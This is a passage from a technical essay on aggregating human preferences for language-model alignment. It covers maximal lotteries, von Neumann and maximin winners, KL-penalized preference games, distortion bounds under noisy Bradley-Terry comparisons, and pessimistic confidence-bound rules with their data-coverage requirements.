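Population-consistency requires that if two separate populations both select the same distribution, their combined population selects it too. Maximal lotteries meet this requirement because each win probability in the combined population is a weighted average of the two original ones, so a distribution that wins at least half the time in both populations also does so in the combined one.

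The maximin winner fails this test. In the three-group population of 100 people, A is the maximin winner. In a second population of 100, 51 people rank the options A, C, B and 49 rank them C, B, A, so A beats both rivals by 51 to 49 and wins again. But when the two populations are combined, C becomes the maximin winner, beating A by 109 to 91 and B by 125 to 75.

Composition-consistency is about clones, which are options that everybody ranks next to each other. It requires that adding clones of one option leave the other options' probabilities unchanged, and that the clones divide their option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Suppose B comes in two wordings, and 70% of people prefer the first. The maximal lottery still gives A 0.5 and C 0.3, and B's 0.2 goes entirely to the first wording, which would win if the two wordings were the only options. If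 B instead came in three wordings that beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, each would get a third of the 0.2.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule meets both requirements, and that the maximal lottery rule is the only randomized rule that does. Random dictatorship passes the merging test and keeps the other options' probabilities unchanged when clones are added, but it doesn't divide the clones' share in the way the clone requirement demands. The theorems assume background conditions, including continuity and the rarity of ties. Brandl and Brandt extend the results from population shares to finite numbers of voters and weaken the continuity condition. They also show that, in this setting, uniqueness depends on an unlimited supply of possible options. If only five options could ever exist, another rule could meet both requirements and sometimes return lotteries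 that are approximately but not exactly maximal.

The merging requirement is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it applies only when both populations select exactly the same distribution. In the merging example, the first population's maximal lottery is 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and the second's is A alone, so the requirement does not constrain the combination. Swamy and colleagues see a practical use for it in combining preference data sets, but their claim that merging populations that agree cannot change the outcome is slightly too strong. Brandl and colleagues note that merging two populations with exactly opposite preferences makes every lottery maximal. The shared lottery is still among the winners, but it may no longer be the only one.

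Near-duplicate responses also need not be clones in the voting theorist's sense. Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones can change the lottery, however close the approximation. Suppose B beats A with probability 0.501, so B gets all the probability. Then add A′, a slightly better wording of A that ties with A and beats B with probability 0.501. A′ loses to neither, so B's probability drops from 1 to 0. The change matters little in head-to-head comparisons, since B would still win 49.9% of the time against A′, but users would see a completely different answer.

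### What a penalty toward a starting policy changes

Language-model training usually adds a penalty for moving away from a starting policy μ. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it: the estimated preferences may be more accurate for responses like those μ produces, and the designer may want to stay close to a policy known to be safe. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

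KL(π,μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

where the sum runs over responses y. In their regularized game, the first player's payoff is

P(π,σ) − τ KL(π,μ) + τ KL(σ,μ),

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Each player pays for its own distance from μ, and the other player receives the payment. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

The two players' payoffs still add up to 1, so the symmetry argument again gives a value of 1/2. But that value now includes the penalties. If π* is the equilibrium policy, then for every rival σ

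P(π*,σ) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*,μ) − τ KL(σ,μ).

π* wins at least half the time against the starting policy μ, and more than half if it has moved away from μ. It also wins at least half the time against any policy that is no farther from μ than π* is. Against a more distant policy, the guaranteed win rate falls below one half by τ times the extra distance. A rival that always gives one response y is at distance log(1/μ(y)) from μ, which is large when μ rarely gives y. If τ = 0.1 and μ(y) = 0.01, this term subtracts 0.46 from the guaranteed win rate, leaving almost nothing.

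The actual loss may be smaller than the bound allows. The equilibrium satisfies an equation that Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write in terms of logits. In terms of probabilities, π*(y) is proportional to

μ(y) exp(P(y,π*)/τ).

Suppose there are two responses, X beats Y with probability 0.60, and the starting policy gives X only 1% of the time. Without a penalty, the von Neumann winner always gives X. With τ = 0.1, the equation multiplies the odds of X by e, about 2.7, so the policy gives X 2.7% of the time and wins about 40% of its duels against X. With τ = 0.01, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the policy gives X more than 99% of the time. A penalized equilibrium therefore only approximates a von Neumann winner, and how closely it does so depends on both τ and the starting policy.

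### When a lottery is unacceptable

Pásztor and colleagues object that the equilibrium's randomness may be undesirable in applications where consistency and reliability are critical. In the three-group example, two people who ask the same question, or one person who asks it twice, get different responses with probability 1 − (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.62. If the question is about a drug dose, a guarantee that the distribution of answers beats every rival at least half the time does little to make up for this inconsistency.

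Brandl and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that lotteries would be highly controversial in high-stakes political elections such as those for the US presidency. They add that maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that most real political elections seem to have one. This is less reassuring for a language model, which chooses among far more responses than an election has candidates, because Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of options grows. In simulations they cite, with 15 voters and spatial preferences, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% with fifty.

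Their better reply is that a risk-averse person may prefer a sure outcome to a single lottery, but this matters less when the group makes the same choice repeatedly. Colleagues who use the three-group lottery to choose where to have lunch will go to A on about 50% of days, to C on about 30% and to B on about 20%. The probabilities can also be shares of something divisible, such as broadcasting time or a budget. For a chatbot with many users, they are roughly the shares of users who receive each response.

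When there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always gives that response. In the earlier example where 51% of people rank X first and the other 49% rank it last, it gives X every time. This contradicts the further claim by Swamy and colleagues that randomizing never makes a significant portion of the population consistently unhappy. Randomizing spreads the disappointment around when preferences form a cycle, but it does not protect a minority from a stable majority. Horwitz and colleagues raise the related problem that an average win rate can hide bad cases. The three-group lottery wins half its duels against B, but the 30% of users who receive C get a response that loses to B three times out of four.

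A designer who wants each user to get a consistent answer and the population to receive A, B and C in the right proportions could draw a response once for each user and store it. But a competitor can look up a stored response before replying. Against such a competitor, the lottery wins 34.5% of the time on average, while giving everyone A would win 40%.

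## How much average satisfaction a worst-case choice can cost

A win probability measures how many people prefer one option to another, but not how strongly. Suppose 51% of people get a utility of 0.6 from response X and 0.5 from response Y, and the other 49% get 0 from X and 1 from Y. If everyone picks the response they like better, X wins 51% of duels. That makes X the Condorcet winner, and therefore both the maximin winner and the von Neumann winner. X's average utility is 0.306, while Y's is 0.745.

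The Borda and Copeland rules also choose X, so this is an objection to relying on win probabilities, not only to worst-case rules. The loss also has no upper limit. If the majority gets 0.01 from X and 0 from Y, X still wins 51% of duels, but Y's average utility is 96 times X's.

In this example each person has their own utilities, whereas the usual Bradley-Terry model uses one set of utilities for the whole population. We can therefore average people's utilities even when majority preferences form a cycle.

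### Distortion

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion. Write U(π) for the average utility that a population gets from policy π. For a given preference matrix P, the distortion of π is the largest possible value of

U(best policy) / U(π)

over all populations whose answers would produce P. A distortion of 1 means that π is certain to be the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that it provides at least half of the best average utility. This is a robustness guarantee against an unknown reward, because it holds whichever utilities lie behind the table. Halpern and colleagues define distortion in this way, for a fixed P. A rule's distortion is its worst case over all tables.

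If people always pick the option they like better, any rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one, as maximin does, has infinite distortion. Requiring each person's utilities to add up to 1 helps some other rules. With m options, the lowest achievable distortion then grows in proportion to √m for randomized rules and m² for deterministic ones, according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025).

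### Hesitation as evidence of intensity

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain much better bounds by assuming that people answer less consistently when they care less. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option, and picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to one person at a time. P(x,y) is the average of these probabilities over the population. The parameter β is the same for everyone. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, but a higher β means less noise. At β = log 99 (about 4.6), a person picks an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 only 1% of the time.

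The noise reverses the result of the first example. At β = 4.6, members of the majority see a gap of only 0.1 between the responses and pick X 61% of the time, while members of the minority pick Y 99% of the time. X wins only 32% of duels, so every rule discussed so far selects Y. X wins most duels again only when β is above about 39, the point at which members of the majority pick X 98% of the time.

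### The bound for the von Neumann winner

Win probabilities still do not determine average utilities exactly, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. Gölz and colleagues place it between two straight lines. For utility gaps from 0 to 1, the curve's height above 1/2 is at most a times the gap and at least b times the gap, where

a = β/4 and b = 1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2.

The first is the curve's slope at zero, and the second is the slope of the line joining its values at gaps of 0 and 1.

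Take one person and look at how far their probability of picking x exceeds 1/2. If they prefer x, the excess is at most a(u(x) − u(y)). If they prefer y, the excess is negative and is at most b(u(x) − u(y)). Since b is no larger than a and utilities are never negative, both expressions are at most a·u(x) − b·u(y). Averaging over people gives

P(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ a·U(x) − b·U(y).

The same inequality holds for policies. Let π be a von Neumann winner and π* the policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half its duels against π*, the left-hand side is at least zero, so

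U(π*)/U(π) ≤ a/b = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)).

This ratio, D, approaches 1 as β falls to zero and is close to β/2 when β is large. At β = 4.6 it is 2.34, so the von Neumann winner provides at least 43% of the best average utility, however many options there are. If errors in the estimated table reduce the winner's guaranteed win rate to 1/2 − e, its guaranteed average utility falls by at most 4e/β.

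No rule can guarantee a lower distortion when each person answers only one comparison. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.29% of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special option and 0.01 from each of the others. Each option then has exactly a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so the data can't be used to identify the special option. Its average utility is 0.0229, against 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.34. With many options, a learner will almost certainly choose one of the others.

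If each person answers several comparisons, a rule might find the special option from patterns in individual answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that reliably selects a Condorcet winner, including the maximin and von Neumann winner rules.

Halpern and colleagues, who write η for β, give the von Neumann winner's bound as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) vanishes as β grows. This agrees with the original theorem but is less informative at moderate noise levels. At β = 2, for example, the exact formula gives D = 1.31, while β/2 is 1.

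### Why the sampling of pairs hurts reward fitting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually fits one utility to everybody's comparisons and then trains a policy to maximize it. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but Gölz and colleagues show that it has the same solution in their setting, and so the same distortion. With no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, both methods select the Borda winner. Its distortion is higher than D at every β, and for large β it is at least about β, or twice that of the von Neumann winner. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this comparison by mistake.)

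Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D² for the Borda winner. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove a bound of 2D, which is lower than D² when β is above about 3.8. Halpern and colleagues' survey, published four months later, still gives the D² bound, which grows with β².

The gap becomes much larger when the policy must stay within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of a starting policy. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses, E, F and G. Nearly everyone gets a satisfaction of 0.1 from E, 0 from F and 1 from G, but 0.045% of people get 1 from F and 0 from E and G. E beats F 73% of the time. E and F both almost always lose to G, but F beats G slightly more often than E does, 0.050% of the time compared with 0.035%.

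If almost all the comparisons involve G, the fitted utility ranks F above E. This ranking does no harm if the policy can choose G. But suppose the starting policy splits its probability between E and F, and gives G so rarely that the divergence limit keeps it rare. Reward fitting then moves nearly all the probability to F, whose average utility is about 1/220 of E's. The von Neumann winner of the restricted game chooses E because it uses the direct comparison between E and F. The winner's distortion stays at or below D, since the proof requires only that the winner beat or tie the best policy allowed.

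Gölz and colleagues use a family of such cases to show that the distortion of reward fitting can grow exponentially in β. These cases require comparison data very different from the starting policy's responses. When the two match, as they may if the starting model generates the data, Gölz and colleagues know of no case worse than the ordinary Borda one, but they leave the upper bound open.

Reward fitting does even worse if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. Suppose β = 5 and the first option gives everyone a utility of 1/3. A second option gives nothing to a third of the people and 0.488 to the rest. It beats the first with probability 0.509, but average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325. Gölz and colleagues repeat this step to build a sequence in which each option narrowly beats the one before, while average utility falls towards zero. If almost all comparisons are between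 neighbours in the sequence, reward fitting ranks the last option first, and its distortion has no upper bound at any β. The von Neumann winner avoids this problem because it uses each pair's win probability separately.

This also matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

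### What a single worst-case response can lose

There appears to be no published distortion bound for the maximin winner in this model. Gölz and colleagues do not consider the rule, and Alipour and Goyal's list of results for deterministic rules does not include it. But the inequality for the von Neumann winner also yields a bound here. Let x be the maximin winner, with value v, and let y* be the response with the highest average utility. Since x beats y* with probability at least v,

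U(x) ≥ U(y*)/D − 2(1 − 2v)/β.

When v = 1/2, the maximin winner has the same guarantee as the von Neumann winner. When v = 0.40 and β = 4.6, the guarantee is lower by 0.087, and it is vacuous if the best average utility is below about 0.20.

By the same inequality, y* beats any rival with probability at least 1/2 − (a − b)U(y*), so v is at least that large. Substituting this into the bound gives a distortion of at most D/(2 − D) when there is enough noise to keep D below 2, which means β below about 3.8.

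| β | Chance of picking an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of the von Neumann winner | Distortion of the Borda winner | Distortion of the maximin winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 | 1.31 to 1.91 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 to 4.69 | at least 2.34 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 10.00 | at least 5.00 |

For large β, Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule based on win margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8, which is 25% worse than the von Neumann winner's β/2. This bound covers a learner that rounds its table and then applies maximin. They also prove the 2D upper bound for the Copeland rule. A designer who must give a single response and cares mainly about average utility therefore has firmer guarantees with Borda or Copeland than with maximin.

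*Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) bounds the maximin winner's distortion under a different assumption, that people rank options partly by their own utility and partly by the population's average utility. If everyone gives the average a weight of at least γ, the distortion is at most m(1 − γ)/γ + 1 for m options. The proof uses the 1/m bound on the maximin winner's worst-case win probability. With equal weights, the distortion bound is 4 for three options and 101 for a hundred.

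### Other sources of noise, and minorities

The reply to the intensity objection works only if people hesitate because little is at stake. Suppose instead that everyone in the first example misclicks 10% of the time, however much they care. X then wins 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1, or 50.8%, of duels, and the rules again choose the response with less than half the average utility. Giving everyone the same β is also a strong assumption. Someone who answers decisively about trivial differences produces the same data as someone with a great deal at stake, and so counts for too much.

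The response with the highest average utility can still serve some users badly. A response that gives 90% of users a utility of 1 and the rest 0 averages 0.9, which is higher than one that gives everyone 0.85. Gölz and colleagues leave fairness for later work and describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the guarantee to groups. Their policy can vary its distribution of responses according to the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, its distortion is at most D for every group at once, measured against the best single distribution for that group. The groups may overlap, but the designer must name them in advance and know who belongs to them. The number of comparisons required is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population, so small groups need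 more data.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary von Neumann approach. The simulated comparisons do not show whether real people hesitate in the way the model assumes.

Protecting unidentified minorities requires more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions on how utilities vary, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of people and their shares of the population. A designer could then optimize, for example, the utility of the worst-off type instead of the average.

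## Lower confidence bounds on win probabilities, with no reference reward

So far the learner has had either the exact preference matrix or an estimate of every entry to within the same error e. In real comparison data the error usually varies between entries, because an established response may have appeared in thousands of comparisons and a new one in a handful. A learner that trusts its estimates can then choose a response because a few comparisons happened to overestimate its win probabilities.

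### Why the highest estimate is a poor guide

The problem is easiest to see in an ordinary bandit, where the learner observes rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two arms whose rewards have means 1 and 0 and standard normal noise. The data contain N − 1 pulls of the better arm and one pull of the worse arm. A learner that picks the arm with the highest observed average chooses the worse arm whenever its single reward exceeds the better arm's average. The expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N. (For large N it is about 0.16, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.) More pulls of the better arm cannot fix this, because the error comes from the single pull of the worse arm. With twenty such bad arms, each pulled once, at least one gives a reward above 1 about 97% of the time.

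The usual remedy is to rank arms by a lower confidence bound. With K arms, the learner subtracts from each arm's average the penalty

b(a) = √(2 log(4K/δ) / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of pulls of arm a and δ is the accepted chance of failure. At δ = 0.05 in the two-arm example, the penalty is 3.19 after one pull and 0.10 after a thousand. The worse arm would have to pay more than about 4.1 on its single pull to be chosen, which happens about twice in 100,000 data sets. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

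Suppose every arm a has a true mean within its penalty b(a) of its observed average. The best arm's true mean is then at most its lower bound plus twice its penalty. The lower-confidence-bound rule chooses an arm whose lower bound is at least as high, and that arm's true mean is at least its own lower bound. So the loss is at most twice the best arm's penalty, however poor the data on the other arms.

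Pessimism can fail when the best arm has little data. If the counts in the example are reversed, with one pull of the better arm and a thousand of the worse, the pessimistic learner picks the worse arm about 98% of the time, while picking the highest average would fail only about 16% of the time. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) considers data with unlimited pulls of some arms and one pull of each of the others. In that setting, the pessimistic rule has a smaller upper bound on its loss than the highest-average rule, unless the well-sampled arms are exactly the worst ones. Pessimism therefore suits data collected by someone who was already choosing fairly well.

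### A utility has no zero point

The same danger exists with comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, construct a problem with four options in which choosing the highest fitted utility loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. The remedy doesn't carry over directly, because comparisons determine utilities only up to an additive constant, so differences in utility have lower confidence bounds but a single option's utility does not.

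Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, note that in language-model data this constant can be different for every prompt.

Ratings would avoid the problem, because they are on a common scale and the ordinary rule applies to them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare the two kinds of data in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. Comparisons have the better guarantee when raters distort the reward severely, for example when their average rating is the square of the true reward. If comparisons are equally biased and noisy, they have no provable advantage. The case for accepting the missing zero point therefore depends on people being better at comparing than at rating.

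Zhu and colleagues supply the zero point with a reference vector v. They assume that an option with features φ has utility θ·φ, where θ is a list of weights. The learner fits the weights, keeps every θ close enough to the fit, and scores an option by the lowest value of θ·(φ − v) among them. In their example, two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals only the weight on the second feature, because the first cancels. With v = 0, the penalty on the option (1, 1) can become arbitrarily large as the regularization shrinks. Subtracting v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), which depends only on the second weight, so the penalty stays bounded. (Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to add up to zero, which would determine the first weight from the second, but the penalty can grow without bound because their formula for it omits that restriction.) As a rule of thumb, they recommend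 using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a reference policy instead. Their learner keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It scores each policy by its average reward minus the reference policy's, under whichever of these functions makes the difference smallest, and picks the policy with the highest score. The reference policy scores zero against itself under every reward function, so the chosen policy scores at least zero under all the functions kept. With high probability, these include the true one, and the chosen policy is then at least as good as the reference. This guarantee requires the true reward function to be among the candidates, and the learner to be able to play the reference policy. Zhan and colleagues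 suggest using the policy that generated one side of the comparisons as the reference. Lee and colleagues' centring step uses the same baseline, since it subtracts the data-collecting policy's average reward on each prompt.

Both methods work, but the choice of baseline can change which option the learner picks. Zhu and colleagues write that subtracting a constant vector "will not change the induced policy". That is true of a learner that maximizes fitted utility, but not of a pessimistic one, because v changes the penalties by different amounts. Suppose X beats Y in 52 of 100 comparisons. A 95% Hoeffding interval puts X's win probability between 0.38 and 0.66, so under the Bradley-Terry model u(X) − u(Y) lies between −0.47 and 0.65. If Y is the reference, Y scores 0 and X scores −0.47, so the learner picks Y. If X is the reference, X scores 0 and Y scores −0.65, so the learner picks X. Favoring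 the reference is sensible if it is a policy already in use and the designer wants clear evidence before replacing it. If there is no such policy, an arbitrary choice of reference decides the outcome.

Translating comparisons into utilities also weakens the bound on the loss, because where one option nearly always wins, a tiny change in the win probability corresponds to a large change in utility. Zhan and colleagues' bound is proportional to κ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns utility differences into win probabilities. For the logistic curve, κ is about 5 if utilities range from 0 to 1, and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5.

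### The rule for win probabilities

A win probability needs no baseline because it is already relative: it compares i with j, and 1/2 always means a draw. Let P̂(i,j) be the share of comparisons that i has won against j, and let h(i,j) be the half-width of its confidence interval. The lower bound is

L(i,j) = P̂(i,j) − h(i,j), with L(i,i) = 1/2.

The certified value of option i is ℓ(i) = min over j of L(i,j), and the learner chooses the option î with the highest certified value. Every rival serves as a reference, and no option is chosen by default. In the example where X wins 52 of 100 comparisons with Y, the half-width is 0.136, so X has a certified value of 0.384, Y has 0.344, and the learner picks X.

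For the half-widths, the learner can use Hoeffding's inequality. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state it for averages of independent yes-or-no outcomes: an average of n outcomes is within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule needs all its intervals to hold at once, so with M pairs the learner gives each pair a failure chance of δ/M:

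h(i,j) = √(log(2M/δ) / (2n(i,j))).

One interval covers both directions of a pair, because P(j,i) = 1 − P(i,j). Going from three options to a hundred raises M, the number of pairs, from 3 to 4,950 but widens each interval by only about 60% for the same n. Having to compare so many more pairs is a bigger problem than the wider intervals.

If every pair of options has the same number of comparisons, using lower confidence bounds instead of the estimated win probabilities doesn't change the learner's choice. This subtracts the same half-width from every estimate for two different options, so the same option has the highest minimum (ties aside).

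### The guarantee in four steps

Let i* be the maximin winner, with pure maximin value v, and let H be the largest half-width in its row, that is, the largest h(i*,j) over all rivals j. Suppose every interval contains the true probability. Then:

1. The chosen option's true worst case is at least its certified value, w(î) ≥ ℓ(î), because L never exceeds P.
2. ℓ(î) ≥ ℓ(i*), because the learner chose the highest certified value.
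3. For every rival j, L(i*,j) ≥ P(i*,j) − 2h(i*,j). The true probability is at most P̂ + h, which is L + 2h.
4. Taking the minimum over j gives ℓ(i*) ≥ v − 2H, because P(i*,j) is never below v and h(i*,j) is never above H.

Therefore

w(î) ≥ v − 2H.

This is the bandit proof with a row of win probabilities in place of a single mean. It improves on the earlier bound of v − 2e, where e was the largest error anywhere in the table. The new bound depends only on the errors in the maximin winner's row, so poor measurements in the rest of the table don't weaken it.

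Step 3 also gives something sharper. The proof never uses the fact that i* is the best option until step 4, so for any option k,

w(î) ≥ min over j of [P(k,j) − 2h(k,j)].

A wide confidence interval does little harm where k beats the rival easily. If the maximin winner's win probabilities are poorly measured, a well-measured second-best option can still provide a useful guarantee.

### The same proof for a randomized choice

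A learner that may randomize chooses the distribution π̂ that maximizes the minimum over j of L(π,j), where L(π,j) = Σᵢ π(i) L(i,j). Solving the earlier linear program with L in place of P gives π̂. The optimal value can now be below 1/2, because L(i,j) and L(j,i) add up to less than 1.

Let π* be a von Neumann winner. The same four steps give

min over j of P(π̂,j) ≥ min over j of L(π̂,j) ≥ min over j of L(π*,j) ≥ 1/2 − 2 max over j of Σᵢ π*(i) h(i,j).

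The last step holds because π* beats every j with probability at least 1/2, and replacing P by L lowers that probability by at most twice the average half-width. The average weights each half-width by the probabilities in π*, so a poorly measured pair matters less if π* gives the option involved low probability.

*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses pessimism in the more general setting of games with several moves, and keeps separate pessimistic estimates for the two players. A preference game needs only one set of estimates because the players' positions are identical. The paper's error bound, like the one here, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and it requires data on the equilibrium strategy against every deviation, not just against itself.

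Pessimism is not always necessary. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies the game with a Kullback-Leibler penalty toward a starting policy. The learner fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the penalized game as if the fit were exact, without subtracting anything for uncertainty. Under a similar coverage condition, its error falls as 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/√n for earlier pessimistic methods. This is possible because the penalty prevents a small change in the opponent's policy from abruptly changing the best reply. With penalty strength τ, the reply's logits move by at most 1/τ times the change in the opponent's policy, so the argument weakens as τ approaches zero. The result applies to the penalized payoff, so it doesn't remove the need for lower bounds when the aim is an unpenalized worst-case win probability.

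### Three groups with uneven data

In the earlier three-group population, P(A,B) = 0.65, P(A,C) = 0.40 and P(B,C) = 0.75. Suppose the learner has 1,000 comparisons of A with B, 1,000 of B with C, and only 25 of A with C. For joint 95% confidence over the three pairs, the half-widths are √(log 120/2000) = 0.049 for the first two pairs and √(log 120/50) = 0.309 for the third. To isolate the effect of the intervals, suppose the estimates equal the true probabilities.

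| Option | Lower bound against A | Lower bound against B | Lower bound against C | Certified value | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The learner picks B, although A is the maximin winner, and loses 0.05 in true worst-case win probability. It would have picked A if it had used the estimates directly.

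The result also holds when the estimates contain sampling error. In repeated data sets of the same size, the direct rule would pick A about 69% of the time and lose about 0.015 on average, while the pessimistic rule would pick B about 98% of the time and lose 0.049. Pessimism does worse in this population, but it protects against other populations that the data cannot rule out. A's chance against C could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.71. If the other estimates are right, choosing A could be as much as 0.26 worse than choosing B, whereas choosing B could be at most 0.15 worse than choosing A.

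B is certified to win with probability at least 0.30 against any rival. The procedure produces a false certificate in at most 5% of data sets, provided that the comparisons are independent and their numbers are fixed in advance. B may not be the best option, but the learner can use upper bounds to limit how far it falls short. If these bounds hold, an option's true worst-case win probability is at most the smallest upper bound in its row. That bound is 0.50 for A and lower for the others, so B's worst-case win probability is at most 0.20 below that of the best choice.

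The general bound is uninformative here because it guarantees only v − 2H = 0.40 − 0.62 = −0.22, which every option satisfies. Using B as the comparison option k instead gives a nontrivial guarantee of 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, because both of B's pairs are well measured.

Randomizing helps considerably. Each lower bound in B's row exceeds the corresponding bound in C's row, so the learner never plays C. The best distribution plays A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.51. Against a rival chosen before the draw, its certified value is 0.40 and its true worst-case value is 0.42. The general bound for randomized choices is 0.17, which is loose but no longer vacuous.

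A Bradley-Terry model fit to the same data would again put A's chance of beating C at about 0.83, inferred mainly from their duels with B. Pessimism does not correct this error, because the confidence set measures only sampling error within the model. A pessimistic learner that assumed the model would therefore conclude with confidence that A beats C.

The pessimistic rule on win probabilities makes no such inference from B, so only direct comparisons of A with C can raise A's certified value. If A keeps winning 40% of them, 245 comparisons are enough for A to overtake B. A learner that can choose its next pair would do well to compare A with C first.

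## What a fixed set of comparisons must contain

A learner often cannot obtain the comparisons it lacks, for example because the data come from a finished annotation project or from the logs of a product that has since changed. More data of the same kind narrows the intervals for pairs that already appear, but not for pairs that never appear. Which pairs must the data include for the worst-case guarantee to improve as the data set grows?

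### Covering an option and covering its duels

When the learner observes rewards, the data only needs to contain many pulls of the best option. Researchers call this single-policy coverage. One simple measure of it, the coverage coefficient, is one divided by the best option's share of the data, so it equals 2 when that option makes up half the data. Jiang and Xie point out that a collector who doesn't know in advance which option matters can do no better than sample all K options evenly, which gives a coefficient of K.

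With comparisons, single-policy coverage means that the good option appears often, regardless of which options it is compared with. Unilateral coverage means that the good option is compared often with every possible alternative. The term "unilateral" comes from game theory, where one player keeps to its equilibrium strategy while the other deviates in any way.

A worst-case win probability calls for unilateral coverage because it is a minimum over rivals. Suppose the data contain n comparisons, of which a share d(i,j) are between i and j. Let i* be the maximin winner, and let C be the largest value of 1/d(i*,j) over its rivals. The largest half-width in i*'s row is then √(C log(2M/δ)/(2n)), where M is the number of pairs and δ the accepted chance of failure. The earlier guarantee for lower confidence bounds, v − 2H, becomes

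w(î) ≥ v − √(2C log(2M/δ)/n).

If i* has never met one of its rivals, C is infinite and the bound says nothing.

An option's bound does not depend on comparisons between two other options. In the three-group example, A is the maximin winner, with a value of 0.40. To guarantee a choice within 0.05 of that value with 95% confidence, the data must include about 3,830 comparisons of A with C, about 106 of A with B, and none of B with C. A beats B easily, so a rough estimate of how often it does is enough.

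The collector usually doesn't know which option's duels to record, and so needs many more comparisons. With 100 options and all pairs equally common, C is 4,950, and a loss of at most 0.05 takes about 48 million comparisons. If every comparison involved the maximin winner, C would be 99 and about 970,000 comparisons would be enough.

For a randomized choice, the data must compare every option that the von Neumann winner π* uses, meaning every option it gives positive probability, with every other option. Let C now be the largest value of π*(i)/d(i,j) over pairs of different options, and let s be the number of options that π* uses. The same argument guarantees a win probability of at least 1/2 − √(2sC log(2M/δ)/n). The extra factor s is often small, since von Neumann winners tend to use few options.

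### Two worlds with the same data

Single-policy coverage cannot replace unilateral coverage. Suppose half of the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C. A and C both always beat B. In World 1, A also always beats C, while in World 2, C always beats A.

The Condorcet winner is A in World 1 and C in World 2, and each appears in half of the comparisons. So the best option has good single-policy coverage in either world, and a learner that knew which world it was in could guarantee a win probability of 0.5. But every comparison in the data has the same result in both worlds, so the learner can't tell them apart however many comparisons it has.

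The learner must therefore use the same policy in both. Let a, b and c be the probabilities it gives to A, B and C. Against A in World 1, it can do no better than draw, and it draws only when it also plays A, so its win probability is a/2. Against C in World 2, its win probability is c/2. These two numbers add up to at most 1/2, because a + c ≤ 1. At least one of them is therefore at most 0.25, however large the data set. (If the learner's policy depends on chance results in the data, the same argument applies to the average values of a and c.)

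Playing A and C half the time each gives a worst-case win probability of 0.25 in both worlds. The randomized lower-confidence-bound rule chooses this mix once it has enough data on the other two pairs. If a learner must give a single response, each of its three options has a worst-case win probability of zero in at least one world.

### What a utility assumption replaces

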